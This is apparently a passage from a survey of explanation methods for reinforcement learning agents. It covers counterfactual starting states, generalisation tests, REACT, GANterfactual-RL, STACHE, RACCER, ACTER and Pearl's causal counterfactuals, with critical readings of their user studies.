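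$$p_0^{\text{expl}}(s_0 \mid \phi) \approx p_0^{\text{test}}(s_0)$$

Developers usually don't know in advance where the agent will start. Frost and colleagues therefore assumed that every reachable state was equally likely to be the starting point, and had the exploration policy visit them evenly. A developer who expects only small changes could limit the exploration to states near the usual paths. An even spread is cautious but can be wasteful. If the agent will always start in the same one of four equally large rooms, about three quarters of the clips will begin in the other three.

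Placing the agent directly in random states would be simpler, but some of those states would be unreachable, like some of the states that generative models produce. Unreachable states are often hard to exclude. If the agent gets to a state by taking legal actions, the state must be reachable, at least in the training environment.

Steering has another advantage for agents with a memory. In the maze with the coloured signal, an agent steered from the start to the halfway point would have seen the signal, so picking the wrong goal would tell us something about its habits, provided its memory kept recording while the exploration policy was in control. We would learn nothing about its habits from the same mistake if it had been placed directly at the halfway point, because it would never have seen the signal.

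### Which changes the clips can anticipate

Frost and colleagues distinguished five ways in which the test environment might differ from training.

| Change at test time | Should the clips help? |
|---|---|
| The agent starts in a new state that it could have reached in training | Yes, if the exploration policy gets there |
| The agent starts in a state that it could not have reached in training | Probably not |
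| The environment looks slightly different, for example because a piece of wall is missing | Yes, if the agent's internal representation barely changes |
| Actions have different effects everywhere | Probably not |
| Actions have different effects in a few states | Partly: the clips don't predict the new effects, but they can show what the agent does afterwards |

The ice in the maze belongs in the last row. A user who had watched the agent continue from the "wrong" row would know it goes to the wrong goal from there, even without knowing about the ice.

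The judgement about unreachable states may be slightly too pessimistic. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents on 40 new starting states that they could have reached in training and on 40 unreachable ones with an unfamiliar layout. Agents whose policies were optimal in more of the reachable states also tended to do better in the unreachable ones. An agent that behaves poorly in an unusual but reachable state may therefore be more likely to behave poorly in unreachable states, though this doesn't show what it would do there.

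### What people predicted after watching the clips

Frost and colleagues tested only the first kind of change, a new but reachable start. They used a gridworld with four connected rooms and recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person watched ten clips and answered ten questions. One group saw random clips from the agent's usual starting room. Another saw "critical" clips from the same room; these clips contained the states where the policy was most certain of its action. The third group saw clips that began in counterfactual states.

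In one task, the agent reliably reached the goal from its usual room but typically failed from another room. Participants saw the agent in that other room and had to pick which of three videos showed what it actually did next. One of the false videos came from a policy that always succeeded, and the other from a policy that failed in a visibly different way.

In the other task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail from a given state. This task used two agents, one that could succeed only from the top left room and one that could succeed only from the bottom right. The top left room was the usual start for all clips, and the questions covered all four rooms.

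| Clips | Picked the real continuation | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical | 14.6% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Counterfactual | 36.4% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

Guessing would pick the real continuation 33.3% of the time. People who saw the counterfactual clips did significantly better than those who saw the other two kinds, but they only reached about chance level. Most of the difference comes from the other groups scoring below chance. They had seen the agent only in its usual room, where it did well, so they probably chose the video in which it succeeded. Their clips accurately showed the agent's behaviour but still left them with a false belief about it.

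The score of 36.4% is also lower than expected if the counterfactual clips had fully corrected that belief. Someone who had learned only that the agent fails in the other room could rule out the successful video and guess between the remaining two, scoring 50% on average. With ten people per group, the result could also reflect a mix of a few who understood the agent well and several whom the clips did not help.

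The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted success or failure. Their scores are also less impressive than they look, because each agent could succeed from only one room in four. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, a person who always answered "fail" would have scored about 75%.

Frost and colleagues thought participants' assumptions were part of the problem. Some seemed to believe that an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere, or that a policy always takes the same action in the same state. Developers with more time and experience might learn more from the clips, but the study did not include any such developers.

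The exploration policy was also hand-coded. It picked a reachable square at random and walked there, which is easy in a small gridworld. Frost and colleagues did this on purpose, to test whether varied clips help people without also testing how well an algorithm can explore. The experiment therefore did not test the harder part of the method, which is learning to explore. They suggested using existing algorithms that learn to spread out over an environment or to acquire distinct skills, but no later user study seems to have tried this. A learned explorer might never find the places that are hard to reach, and a user who saw no failures there could conclude that the agent behaves well in them.

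The study did not include a group that saw the agent placed directly on random reachable squares. In this gridworld, those clips would have been much like the counterfactual ones. The results therefore support showing the agent from varied starting points, but they are not evidence that steering it to those points is better than placing it there.

### Altering the start to measure generalisation

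Other researchers have changed an agent's starting state to measure how well it copes, without trying to explain its behavior. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent encounters when it follows its own policy from the usual start. Off-policy states are those it could reach with a different policy. Unreachable states are valid, but no policy leads to them from the usual start.

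They studied Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along the line segments of a board while avoiding enemies. To produce off-policy states, they made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or handed it a game that a person or another agent had begun. To produce unreachable states, they built their own version of the game and altered the board before play. For example, they removed enemies, filled in up to four line segments or moved the player to a random position.

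The agent did worst after the last two of these changes, often standing still until the episode ended without completing any segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although this left it at least as close to finishing the level. The altered games were not much harder in themselves. Agents trained on boards with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and agents trained with random player positions earned 90%.

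This casts doubt on the third row of the table above, where the clips help only if a small change to the environment leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. A missing piece of wall looks harmless to a person, but it could still change the agent's behaviour, as a filled line segment did.

Witty and colleagues also compared the agent's estimate of each state's value with the return it then earned. In normal play the errors were small and could be positive or negative, but in off-policy and unreachable states the agent consistently overestimated its return. Scores such as the HIGHLIGHTS gap and last-state importance depend on these estimates, so they may be least reliable in the unfamiliar states where a user most needs help choosing clips.

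Starting each training episode with 50 random actions made training more varied, and the resulting agent earned almost twice as much reward as the original agent, both from human starts and on the altered boards.

A more recent study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the problem isn't limited to one game or one kind of agent. The researchers altered Atari games, mostly in ways that made them easier, such as stopping all the cars on a road the player must cross. They tested people and agents on 15 games, and people's scores rose in 13. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

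Testing an agent in situations it does not normally reach can reveal things that other explanations miss. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to use the paddle's position to work out where the ball is. Their performance drops when an experimenter hides the opponent or changes how it moves. Saliency maps of a Pong agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent is watching everything that matters but doesn't show that it relies on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

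### Searching for varied behaviour

An experimenter who changes the starting position by hand has to guess which changes will be revealing. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for starting positions. The algorithm begins with ten random positions, each encoded as a string of bits, and runs the policy from each one. It then makes new positions by combining strings and flipping bits, keeps the ten that score best, and repeats this for 40 generations. The user sees the trajectories from the final ten positions.

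The score of a trajectory $\tau$ depends on the set $\mathcal{T}$ of trajectories already found:

$$F(\tau,\mathcal{T}) = D_g(\tau,\mathcal{T}) + \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left\| \begin{pmatrix} D_l(\tau) \\ C(\tau) \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} D_l(t) \\ C(t) \end{pmatrix} \right\|$$

$D_g$ is the distance between the trajectory's path and the nearest other path. $D_l$ is the share of all states that the trajectory visits, and $C$ is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took. Altmann and colleagues were especially interested in trajectories where the agent is unsure, but any difference in certainty raises the score, so a trajectory where the agent is very certain also scores well if the agent is unsure in the others.

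Altmann and colleagues trained an agent in an open gridworld and stopped soon after it had learned to reach the target from its one starting position. The agent mostly succeeded from random positions too, but REACT found starts that led to a wider range of outcomes, including some from which it never reached the target. They also compared three policies for a robot arm at different stages of training. The policies' returns showed no informative difference from random starts, but from the starts that REACT found, returns became more variable with longer training, which the researchers took as a likely sign of overfitting.

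A follow-up, *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025), tested this more thoroughly, with mixed results. It scored each set of trajectories by "fidelity", its term for roughly how widely the returns vary.

| Policy | REACT | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Open gridworld | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Gridworld with holes | 2.13 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm, early in training | 0.84 | 0.11 |
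| Robot arm, partly trained | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm, fully trained | 0.14 | 0.17 |

REACT did better than random starts in the gridworlds and for the arm's earliest policy, but no better for its two later policies. The search on the arm was much shorter than in 2024, with 10 starting states and 40 generations instead of 30 and 1,000, and it varied only the gripper's position, not the target's.

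This kind of fidelity does not measure faithfulness, because a policy that behaves equally well wherever it starts will score close to zero, however accurately the clips portray it. This is probably why the fully trained arm scored so low. Altmann and colleagues pointed out that REACT's clips of this arm still covered more of the space around it, which could help show that the policy is robust. They did not test whether people learned more from these clips.

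Related search methods can look specifically for failures. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used algorithms that reward new kinds of behaviour to search for varied faults in a policy, which suits a tester who wants a list of things to fix.

A user cannot estimate how often the agent will fail from REACT's clips, because REACT picks trajectories for being unlike one another. Four failures among its ten clips would not mean that the agent fails 40% of the time. Frost and colleagues' clips could support such an estimate, but only if the exploration policy visits each state about as often as the agent will start in it after deployment.

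## What smallest change would have led to a different decision or outcome?

Researchers explain a single decision by looking for a small change to the state that would have altered the agent's action. For an outcome such as a crash, they look for a small change to the agent's earlier actions that would have led to a different result. These changes can show how close the agent came to a different decision or outcome, which clips of its behavior from other starting points don't show.

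### Redrawing a game frame

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, built a system that redraws a frame of an Atari game so that the agent would choose a different action. In one Space Invaders example, the agent was going to move left and shoot, but removing a single alien from the frame makes it move right instead.

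An encoder network compresses the frame into a short code, and a second network is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from that code. The encoder is trained to make those predictions inaccurate, so the code keeps the scenery but loses whatever the agent bases its choice on. A generator network learns to redraw the frame from the code and the agent's action probabilities. Feeding it the same code with different probabilities gives a counterfactual frame. Arbitrary probabilities tend to produce odd pictures, so another network searches for probabilities that the agent could plausibly output.

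Thirty people rated the realism of the frames from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97 and redrawn ones 4.00. Another 60 people then tried to tell a normal agent from a flawed one that could not see its own ship. The two agents scored about equally well, and the flaw was not apparent from videos of their play.

| Altered frames shown | Found the flawed agent from videos alone | Found it after the explanations | Named the flaw afterwards |
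|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The second group saw real frames, taken from 25 million recorded steps, in which the agent had chosen another action. Even with so many to choose from, the nearest frame was often very different from the original, with many aliens added or removed. In one of them the flawed agent's ship had moved, which hid the flaw. In the redrawn frames its ship never moved, and that was a strong clue. (The comparison has a small weakness: the researchers set one training weight specially for the flawed agent, to make the changes to its frames easier to see.)

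*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), which the bike-sharing test used in a version for numerical states, originally worked on game frames too. It sorts recorded frames into groups by the action the agent took, then trains a generator to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another, much as image software turns horses into zebras. A second network checks that the result looks real and belongs to the new group. The generator must also be able to turn the result back into the original, which discourages needless changes.

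They scored each redrawn frame $s'$ against the original $s$ with three measures:

$$\text{validity} = \frac{N_T}{N}, \qquad \text{proximity} = 1 - \frac{\|s-s'\|_1}{255\,S}, \qquad \text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\|s-s'\|_0}{S}$$

Here $N$ is the number of redrawn frames, $N_T$ is the number of those that make the agent take the intended action, and $S$ is the number of colour values in a frame. Proximity falls as the total size of the changes grows, and sparsity falls as more values change. Average proximity differed little between the methods, ranging from 0.992 to 0.998, because most of a frame is background, so even losing the player's character would barely lower it.

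The two methods did differ in validity. With GANterfactual-RL, the agent chose the intended action for 46% to 70% of redrawn frames, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the method of Olson and colleagues. That method's 17% and 18% were for the two Space Invaders agents, which have six actions, so it did about as well as chance there. Both methods may do better in real play, because the agents use the last four frames to detect motion, and Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of the same redrawn frame.

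If the low figure is roughly right, the frames that helped people find the flawed agent mostly did not have the effect their captions described. People could still find it because the task only required them to notice which object never changed. Huber and colleagues showed example frames in which GANterfactual-RL also leaves the ship in place for the flawed agent and moves it for the normal one, but they did not test whether people could use these frames.

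The GANterfactual-RL paper's own user study gave participants a harder task. Three Pac-Man agents had been trained on different rewards: one for the ordinary score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most, one for eating power pills, and one for staying alive. Participants saw five frames from each agent and named the objects that mattered most to it. Those who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8 out of three points, those who saw the older method's averaged 1.18, and those who saw GANterfactual-RL's averaged 1.65. GANterfactual-RL's advantage over each of the other two conditions was statistically significant.

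Each group began with 30 people, but the researchers excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was not looking at the counterfactuals, which could only apply to people who were shown them. The remaining 23 may therefore have been more attentive than the group without counterfactuals. Better understanding also did not help participants choose the right agent for a goal, such as scoring points or surviving.

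### Why a convincing frame may be unreachable

According to Saulières, three of the five methods that explain through counterfactual states use generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. The generator learns what single frames look like, but not which frames can follow a given frame. Some of the resulting errors are obvious. One frame from Olson and colleagues for the game Seaquest contains two submarines, although the player only ever has one. Saulières reproduces a Pac-Man frame, made with the same method, that is missing Ms Pac-Man.

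A frame without visible errors can be more misleading than one with them. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car that has crashed into another. One altered frame shows it safe in the lane to its left, and a second shows it safe in the lane to its right. Both look like ordinary traffic, but the agent could only have moved right, because another car had been blocking the left lane a few seconds earlier. Neither frame shows that.

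### Finding the nearest change exactly

When a state is a short list of features and not an image, a generator is unnecessary. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, search the neighbouring states one by one. They measure the distance between two states as

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

so moving one square costs 1, and so does changing a colour. The algorithm starts from the state in question and asks the policy what it would do in every state at distance 1. Where the action stays the same, it carries on to that state's neighbours, and where the action changes, it stops. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. The connected set of states with the same action is the robustness region.

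In the gridworld with the ice, the agent with the blue key moves right at the start, on the ice and on the first two squares of the top row, so the robustness region has four states. The only change of size 1 that alters its action at the start is giving it the red key.

Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a standard taxi game, in which the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. When a fully trained agent was about to pick up the passenger, the region contained three states, which differed only in the destination. This is correct, because the agent should pick up the passenger whatever the destination, but not if the taxi or the passenger is somewhere else. When the agent decided to drive south, the region contained 125 of the game's 500 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drove north from the same state, and its region contained a single state.

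The size of a region is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent should do. In a second game, Elashkin and Grumberg called a decision to move forward brittle because its region contained only two states, and they warned that slight noise would change the decision. But an agent that has to turn somewhere must act differently on neighbouring squares, and the agent in that game can't slip to another square by accident.

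The search queries the policy directly, so its results always match what the policy would do, but it can query states that the agent could never enter. Only 404 of the taxi game's 500 states are reachable, and a network's outputs for the other 96 may be an accident of training. Which change is smallest also depends on how the user has divided the state into features, since changing a passenger's destination counts the same as moving the taxi by one square.

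### Changes the agent could bring about

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, dealt with reachability by searching over actions. Their algorithm starts from the present state $x$ and looks for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads to a state $x'$ in which the policy would choose the action the user asked about, $a'$. It scores a sequence by three costs:

$$R(x,A) = \text{len}(A)$$

$$F(x,A) = 1 - \prod_{i} \text{softmax}\big(Q(x_i,\cdot)\big)[a_i]$$

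$$S(x,A,a') = 1 - P\big[M(x') = a' \mid x' = A(x)\big]$$

Reachability, $R$, is the number of actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Fidelity, $F$, depends on how likely the policy is to take this path. (Other papers use "fidelity" for other things.) The softmax function turns the Q-values in each state $x_i$ along the path into probabilities, and the formula multiplies those of the actions taken. Stochastic certainty, $S$, depends on how often the sequence works in an environment with chance events: the algorithm replays it ten times and counts how often the policy $M$ then chooses $a'$. Despite their names, lower is better for all three, and the search minimises

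$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

with equal weights in the experiments.

RACCER cannot try every possible sequence, so it grows a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action.

1. Start at the root, which is the present state, and follow promising branches down to a leaf.
2. Try every action from the leaf, and add the resulting states to the tree. Where chance plays a part, sample several results of the same action.
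3. Score the new states by $L$, and pass the scores back up to the root.
4. After 300 rounds, discard every state in which the policy would not choose $a'$, and return the remaining one with the lowest $L$.

At each node $n$ on the way down, the algorithm picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left\{ \bar v(n,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}} \right\}$$

where $\bar v(n,a)$ is the average score of the states found through action $a$ (higher meaning a lower cost), $N(n)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(n,a)$ is the number of times the search took that action there. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $C$ sets how strongly.

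The fidelity cost is an awkward measure of what the policy would do. In the gridworld with the ice, softmax turns the starting Q-values of 8 for "right" and 7.29 for "up" into probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. But an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value goes right every time. Three such steps would have a fidelity cost of $1 - 0.67^3 = 0.70$, even though the agent would certainly take them. Multiplying every reward by ten wouldn't change the agent's choices, but it would raise the probability of "right" from 0.67 to 0.999 and reduce the cost almost to zero. The cost can rank paths of the same length within one task, but its absolute size means little.

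### How RACCER compared with a generator

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER against GANterfactual-RL in two small games. In the first, an agent on a five-by-five board must line up with a dragon and shoot it. Trees and walls block the middle of the board and can reappear after the agent chops them down. The second, Frozen Lake, has icy squares on which a move sometimes fails.

| For a fully trained agent | Dragon game: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon game: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
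|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Answers that obey the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers that produce the requested action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Reachability cost | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Fidelity cost | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Certainty cost | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

If the reachability scale runs up to the limit of 20 actions, RACCER's answers were about three actions away. The researchers looked for GANterfactual-RL's answers in a tree of the same depth and gave the worst score, 1, to any they couldn't find. Its scores were near 1, so they found almost none of its answers within 20 actions.

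The comparison favours RACCER because its search minimises the same three quantities that the test measures and discards any state that fails to produce the requested action. RACCER's averages also leave out the requests it couldn't answer, while GANterfactual-RL's cover every request. Most of the unanswered requests had no answer, because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. Excluding those, RACCER failed to answer 43 of 500 requests in the dragon game (8.6%) and 5 of 400 in Frozen Lake (1.25%).

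When the agent was trained for only a tenth of the time, RACCER's answers kept their quality, although it answered just 43.5% of the requests in Frozen Lake. GANterfactual-RL got worse: only 47% of the states it generated for the dragon game were valid under the rules, and only 20% of its Frozen Lake states produced the requested action. Gajcin and Dusparic had expected this, because a partly trained agent acts somewhat erratically, which makes the groups of states the generator learns from harder to tell apart.

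In the user study, 121 people saw explanations of two dragon-hunting agents and then predicted the agents' actions in new states. Those shown RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.2% of the time, significantly more often than those shown GANterfactual-RL's, who were right 70.9% of the time. The RACCER group also rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and complete. But when asked which agent would be cheaper and which would be faster, the groups chose correctly 53% and 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every participant saw counterfactuals, so the study can't show whether either method is better than no explanation.

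Requiring reachability can also rule out useful explanations. Suppose a user of the gridworld with the ice asks why the agent goes right at the start instead of up. The agent can't swap keys, and it wouldn't go up from any square it can reach with a blue key, so RACCER finds no counterfactual. The informative change is to give the agent a red key, which STACHE finds at once because it ignores reachability.

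### Working back from a failure

People often want an explanation because something went wrong, and they want to know what earlier change would have prevented it. Gajcin and Dusparic designed ACTER for this. A user defines a failure, such as a collision. ACTER takes the last $k$ actions before the failure, $A = (a_{n-k}, \dots, a_{n-1})$, and searches for an alternative sequence $A^*$ that starts from the same state and avoids the failure.

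The alternative must prevent the failure in the original episode, with the other cars or the weather behaving as they did then, which requires control over the simulator's chance events. ACTER calls this validity and accepts no sequence without it. Four further properties compete with one another:

- **Proximity** is the average difference between the old and new actions. For actions such as "change lane", this is the share of actions that differ.
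- **Sparsity** is the number of actions that differ.
- **Stochastic uncertainty**, in spite of its name, is the probability that the new sequence avoids the failure when chance events turn out differently, so higher is better.
- **Recency** makes earlier changes cost more, since people tend to imagine changing the latest events:

$$R(A,A^*) = \frac{2}{k(k+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} i \cdot \mathbb{1}[a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}]$$

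(The printed formula lacks the factor $i$. Without it, changing one action out of five would always cost 0.07, but the reported averages for methods that change a single action run from 0.09 to 0.31.)

ACTER uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives, so nobody has to choose weights in advance to combine the objectives into one score. The algorithm starts with slightly altered copies of the failed sequence, and in each generation it combines and mutates them to make new ones. One sequence dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The algorithm ranks old and new sequences together, and those that no other dominates come first and survive into the next generation. If there isn't room for a whole group of equally ranked sequences, it keeps those that least resemble the rest. The final sequences make different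 trade-offs between the objectives.

### Fewer changes or more certainty

Suppose a car crashes, and we use ACTER to examine its last five actions. The numbers below are invented. All three action sequences would have avoided the crash in the original episode.

| Sequence | Share of actions changed | Recency cost | Chance of avoiding the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: change lane at the last step | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/15 = 0.07 | 0.6 |
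| B: slow down three steps and two steps before the crash | 2/5 = 0.4 | (3 + 2)/15 = 0.33 | 0.9 |
| C: slow down four steps and three steps before the crash | 2/5 = 0.4 | (4 + 3)/15 = 0.47 | 0.8 |

B dominates C because it changes as many actions, changes them later and works more often. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A changes less but depends on a gap in the next lane, while B works in most traffic. ACTER would return both A and B, and the user could choose between them.

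A method with a single score would have to rank A against B. If the score were the sum of the first two measures plus $w$ times the chance of still crashing, A would score $0.27 + 0.4w$ and B $0.73 + 0.1w$. B would have the lower, and therefore better, score whenever $w$ was above about 1.5, but few users could say in advance whether their own $w$ was 1 or 2.

### What ACTER found

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 crashes of a highway-driving agent and on 62 tomato plant deaths in a farming simulation, where the agent decides each day how much to water its plant or whether to harvest it. ACTER looked back over five actions for each crash and ten for each plant death. Each baseline picked a single moment, such as the one with the largest HIGHLIGHTS gap or the one where the agent was least certain, and tried random replacements for the action taken there.

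ACTER found action sequences that avoided 89% of the crashes, compared with 53% for the best baseline. Its sequences worked in 85% of the simulated traffic conditions, compared with 76% for the best baseline. On average, they changed 1.5 of the five actions, and ACTER offered 2.36 alternatives per crash. On the farm, ACTER found a way to prevent every plant death, but picking the moment with the largest HIGHLIGHTS gap did so for 92%. Many plants had died because the agent failed to harvest them in time, so harvesting earlier was often enough to prevent the death. The paper describes ACTER's sequences as the most robust there too, but its table lists a robustness of 0.0 for every method that produced any sequences.

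ACTER outperformed the baselines partly because it searched more widely, while they could change only one action at a moment fixed beforehand. But the baseline results indicated how each agent's certainty related to its failures, which ACTER's output did not. On the highway, changing the action at the least certain moment prevented 53% of the crashes, and changing it at the most certain moment prevented only 15%. On the farm, changing the action at the most certain moment worked for 90% of the plants, and changing it at the least certain moment worked for none. Gajcin and Dusparic concluded that the driving agent tended to fail where it was unsure, and that the farming agent was confidently wrong.

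A user study also tested whether ACTER's sequences help people diagnose crashes. Sixty people studied ten crashes with explanations, then looked at nine new ones without any. Half had seen ACTER's full sequences, and half had seen only which action to change, not what to change it to. Both groups did about as well on the new crashes. Those who had seen the full sequences found the responsible action in 42.6% of cases and proposed a change that worked in 17.0%, compared with 42.2% and 18.5% for the other group. However, they were significantly more confident that they understood the agent, and rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable.

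### Learning better doses and thrusts

*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, by Dong, Zhang and Feng, searches for better continuous actions, such as doses of insulin, by training a second policy. It measures the change from the recorded actions $a_i$ to new actions $a'_i$ in relative terms, with a small constant $\delta$ to avoid dividing by zero:

$$D = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

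The aim is the trajectory $\tau'$ with the smallest $D$ among those that earn more total reward $G$ than the recorded one. Since that is hard to solve directly, the second policy learns to maximise the expected value of

$$G(\tau') - \lambda D$$

This is no longer a search for the smallest change that brings an improvement. The policy will make a large change in dose if the gain is large enough, and $\lambda$ sets what counts as enough. The insulin experiments used $\lambda = 1$.

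In one example, a recorded hour of treatment for a simulated diabetes patient earned a reward of 12.8, and slightly different doses would have earned 13.7. Users can also require particular actions in certain states, for instance to follow a doctor's instruction to give 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

On Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing task, at least one of several attempts by the researchers' method beat the recorded trajectory for 81% of the test trajectories. Rerunning the original policy achieved this for 61%, so many of the recorded trajectories were poor even by that policy's standard. The policy had trained for only 3,000 steps, so it probably left plenty of room for improvement. When the researchers forced the engines off whenever the lander was drifting slowly sideways, the success rate fell to 31%. On the insulin task, the method beat the baseline both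 with and without fixed actions.

### Advice about the task or an explanation of the policy

Two driving agents could take the same five actions in the same traffic and crash for different reasons. One has learned never to brake, because braking reduces its reward. The other usually brakes in time but misjudged the distance this time. ACTER would search for the same sequences in both cases, because it uses the recorded actions, the simulator and the definition of failure, but not the policy. It returns advice about driving, which can be just what a user needs, for instance to know when to take over the wheel, but can't explain how the two agents differ.

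To explain the policy, the search has to account for what the policy tends to do. Suppose that in the invented crash above, the agent gave the lane change in sequence A a probability of 0.3, and gave slowing down in sequence B a probability of 0.01 each time. B is the better advice because it avoids the crash more often, but the user learns more about the agent from A, since the agent came close to changing lanes and would have escaped if it had. B also becomes informative about the agent if the user learns how unlikely it was, because that suggests the agent hardly ever brakes.

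RACCER requires the policy to choose the requested action in the final state, and its fidelity measure favours paths that the policy would be likely to take. Gajcin and Dusparic defend the preference for likely paths with an example in which an agent can pick up either a red or a blue key. A counterfactual may show that the agent would have gone to the door if it had first picked up the red key. If the agent's policy makes it more likely to pick up the blue key, they argue, this misrepresents its behaviour and could mislead the user. The objection is fair if the user wants to know how the agent might have come to act differently. But a user who wants to know whether the key affects the decision can learn that from the counterfactual, however rarely the agent picks up the red key.

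Only one version of the method for continuous actions uses the original policy. It follows that policy in some states and is free to improve on it in the rest. On Lunar Lander, this version found an improvement for 65% of the trajectories, compared with 81% for the unrestricted version. Although it succeeded less often, it shows how the agent could have done better while keeping part of its behaviour unchanged.

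In their 2026 bike-sharing test, Gajcin and colleagues combined the two lines of work by replacing RACCER's tree with NSGA-II, the algorithm behind ACTER, while keeping RACCER's three costs. One variant, RACCER-Advance, searches forward from the present state. The other, RACCER-Rewind, goes back several steps and changes the agent's past actions, as ACTER does, but favors pasts that the policy would likely have produced.

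| Method | Seconds per answer | Share of state features changed |
|---|---|---|
| RACCER with tree search | 191 | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 | 59% |
| GANterfactual-RL, after training | under 0.001 | 69% |

Even the 31% is about 12 of the 38 features, which is hardly a small change. Some of these changes are unavoidable when the search runs through a simulator, because customers keep renting bikes and the weather keeps changing while the agent acts. A user who sees a dozen differences between two states can't tell which ones changed the agent's decision.

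All four methods found an answer for 99% of the states, compared with RACCER's 75% and 81% in the two small games, but their task was easier. The researchers accepted any state in which the agent chose a different action, and an action consists of a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, so sending six bikes instead of seven would have counted as a different decision.

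## When does a simulated alternative show what would really have happened?

COViz and many other methods described so far restart a simulator and try a different action. If the simulator is random, chance events may also differ in the rerun. A car that crashed in the original run may avoid the crash because it changed lanes, or only because the truck ahead happened not to brake. Many reruns would show how often changing lanes leads to a crash, but not whether it would have prevented the original crash.

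The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes interventional questions, about how often an action leads to an outcome, from counterfactual questions, about what the action would have led to on one particular occasion, given everything that happened then. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, give the example of a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court wants to know whether the scans would have saved her. The survival rate of screened patients isn't enough to answer this, because the timing of her death is evidence about her disease. If she died soon after the refusal, the cancer was probably aggressive, and scans would have been less likely to save her than if she had lived for another two years.

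### Pearl's three steps

Answering such a question requires a structural causal model:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

The function $f$ contains the rules of the environment, and the hidden term $U_t$ stands for all the chance events at time $t$. Pearl's procedure then has three steps:

1. **Abduction:** work out from what happened which values $U_t$ could have had, and how likely each of them is.
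2. **Action:** replace the agent's action with the alternative.
3. **Prediction:** use $f$ to compute the result, with the inferred values of $U_t$ in place of new random ones.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the use of this procedure in reinforcement learning to Buesing and colleagues (2019), who inferred the noise behind a recorded trajectory and then ran another policy with the same noise.

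What to hold fixed in a simulated alternative isn't always obvious. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) changes the car's manoeuvre but keeps the other road users' movements exactly as they were. This is reasonable for a pedestrian who never noticed the car, but another driver might have braked if the car had swerved. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) instead lists other agents' intentions among the hidden facts that should be inferred from what happened, a step called abduction. The simulation can then keep the driver's intentions fixed and still let the driver react to the swerve.

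### Three models that fit the same data

Suppose action a succeeds with probability 0.9 and action b with probability 0.5. The agent took a, and it failed. Would b have succeeded?

Every such occasion belongs to one of four kinds, depending on what each action would have done. The table shows how common each kind is under three causal models.

| Kind of occasion | Independent noise | Shared noise | Opposed noise |
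|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions would succeed | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Only a would succeed | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Only b would succeed | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Neither would succeed | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Chance that b would have succeeded, given that a failed** | **0.5** | **0** | **1** |

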